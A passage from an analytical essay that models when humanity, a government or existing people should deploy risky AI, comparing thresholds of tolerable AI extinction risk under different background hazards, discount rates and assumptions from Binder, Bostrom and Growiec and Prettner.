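Binder also derives a limit on the wait that does not depend on how safety improves. Deploying today gives a 90% chance of success in this example. Even if AI later became perfectly safe, waiting would be worse once the chance of surviving that long fell below 90%. That happens after about 58 years at a hazard of one in six per century, 105 years at 0.1% a year, and 9,200 years at one in 87,000 a year. If the hazard stays above some minimum for ever, it is therefore always best to deploy eventually, however dangerous AI remains. That condition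 fails under the time-of-perils hypothesis.

Underestimating the background hazard adds more to the total risk than overestimating it. Suppose the planner assumes a hazard of one in six per century but the true rate is one in 87,000 a year. Humanity then deploys AI after 17 years, at a total risk of 1.8% instead of 0.09%. If the planner assumes the lower rate but the higher one is true, humanity waits 68 years and the total risk is 11.6% instead of 4.8%, so deploying immediately would have been better.

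If the two rates are equally likely, the best wait is about 24 years, close to the best wait at their average. Averaging the rates works here because the wait is short compared with the horizon at either rate, but it was badly misleading for estimating the length of humanity's future.

Binder's planner does not discount the future and assumes that AI removes the whole hazard. Bostrom's appendices contain a more general formula for individual deaths, and applying the same mathematics to extinction gives:

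q = (m − m′)/(m + ρ + λ)

With no discounting and no remaining hazard, this is Binder's rule. If AI leaves the hazard unchanged, the threshold is zero, so the planner keeps waiting for AI to become safer unless it brings some other benefit. If AI removes a hazard of one in six per century and ρ is 3%, the planner deploys when the risk falls to 1.4%. In the corresponding choice between now and never, without growth, the threshold was 5.7%. The option to wait lowers the threshold because refusing to deploy today no longer means giving up AI for good.

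### Actors who fear for their own survival

A government or company deciding when to deploy AI may care more about its own survival than humanity's. Binder points out that such an actor would accept a riskier system because its background hazard is higher, since many events could destroy a government without killing everyone. If a government faced a 1% chance of destruction each year and expected AI to remove that danger, it would deploy at an AI risk of 9.1%, with λ still at 0.1. Humanity's threshold at a hazard of 0.1% a year is 0.99%, so the government would impose about nine times the risk that would be best for everyone.

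Binder infers that sharing a safety technique could sometimes increase the danger. If the AI risk is 15% and a new technique lowers it to 8%, the risk is then below the government's threshold but still far above humanity's, so the government deploys at once.

The new technique could be harmful, but the two thresholds alone don't make it so. Without it, ordinary safety progress would have brought the risk down to 9.1% in about five years, and the government would have deployed then. Humanity would have faced a higher AI risk plus five more years of other dangers. The technique is harmful only if something would have stopped the government during those years, such as an international agreement or a change of leadership.

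### If only existing people count

Bostrom's 97% threshold is based on life expectancies of 40 years without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, which correspond to death rates of 2.5% and 0.07% a year. The background hazard raises both rates if AI does not affect it, but only the 2.5% rate if AI removes it.

| Background hazard | AI leaves it unchanged | AI removes it |
|---|---|---|
| None (published, rounded there to 97%) | 97.1% | 97.1% |
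| 1 in 87,000 a year | 97.1% | 97.1% |
| 0.1% a year | 93.4% | 97.3% |
| 1 in 6 per century | 90.5% | 97.3% |

Without superintelligence, people die of age and illness long before an extinction is likely. Even the highest hazard is only about a fourteenth of the ordinary death rate, so removing it adds almost nothing to the case for AI. But once AI has cured ageing, the same hazard is about two and a half times the remaining death rate, so the threshold falls to 90.5% if AI leaves the hazard unchanged.

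If AI removes the background hazard m but brings no medical advances, the highest tolerable AI risk for existing people is m/(m + 2.5%), where 2.5% is their annual death rate. This is 6.8% if the removable hazard is one in six per century and 3.8% if it is 0.1% a year. Bostrom's 97% therefore depends almost entirely on the assumption that superintelligence would cure ageing, rather than on protection against war or pandemics.

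Time preference lowers the tolerable AI risk much more than the background hazard does. With a time preference of 3% and no change in the quality of life, the tolerable risk is 44% without a background hazard. With the highest background hazard, it is 43% if AI leaves that hazard unchanged and 46% if AI removes it.

Ordinary mortality also affects the timing of launch far more than the background hazard does. Under Bostrom's formula, with λ at 0.1 and no discounting, existing people would launch superintelligence when its risk falls to 19.4%. A background hazard of one in six per century changes this to 19.1% if AI does not affect the hazard, or 20.6% if AI removes it. Binder's planner, who cares about the survival of humanity and not of particular people, would wait until the risk was 1.8%. The choice of whose survival to count therefore changes the acceptable risk tenfold, far more than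 any of the three hazards does within Bostrom's model.

### What a modeller should report

A modeller should state how much of the background hazard successful AI would remove, because that assumption matters most when θ is above 1. The modeller should also state when AI would reduce the hazard, and whether the hazard would eventually fall without AI.

The discount rate also needs explaining, because it may already include an allowance for extinction risk. Suppose a modeller uses an effective rate of 0.2% a year and believes in a removable hazard of one in six per century. If the 0.2% is pure time preference, the threshold for tolerable AI risk at θ = 1.5 is 48%. If it already includes the hazard, pure time preference is only about 0.02%, and the threshold is 91%. At an effective rate of 3%, the two readings give nearly the same threshold, 6.0% and 6.3%.

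The background hazard needs only a sentence if AI leaves it unchanged and the planner discounts at 3%, because no plausible hazard rate changes the threshold much. If AI can remove the hazard, or the planner is patient, modelers should calculate the threshold at two hazard rates, one for natural causes alone and one that also includes human-made dangers. They should report these thresholds to at most two significant figures, since the hazard estimates differ too much to justify more precision.

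Models could also usefully report how likely AI must be to remove the hazard before the decision changes. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.38% by 2100, and their forecasts imply a hazard of about 0.008% a year from everything else. Treating the AI figure as a one-off risk, Growiec and Prettner's planner with θ = 1.5 and ρ = 3% would accept a risk of up to 0.28% if AI left the other dangers unchanged, and up to 0.55% if AI removed them all. The planner would therefore reject AI in the first case and accept it in the second. The decision changes when the chance of removal reaches about 37%, or about 7% if ρ is 0.2%. These break-even figures are somewhat too low, because the 0.38% includes the possibility that nobody builds advanced AI this century, and the risk from building it would be higher.
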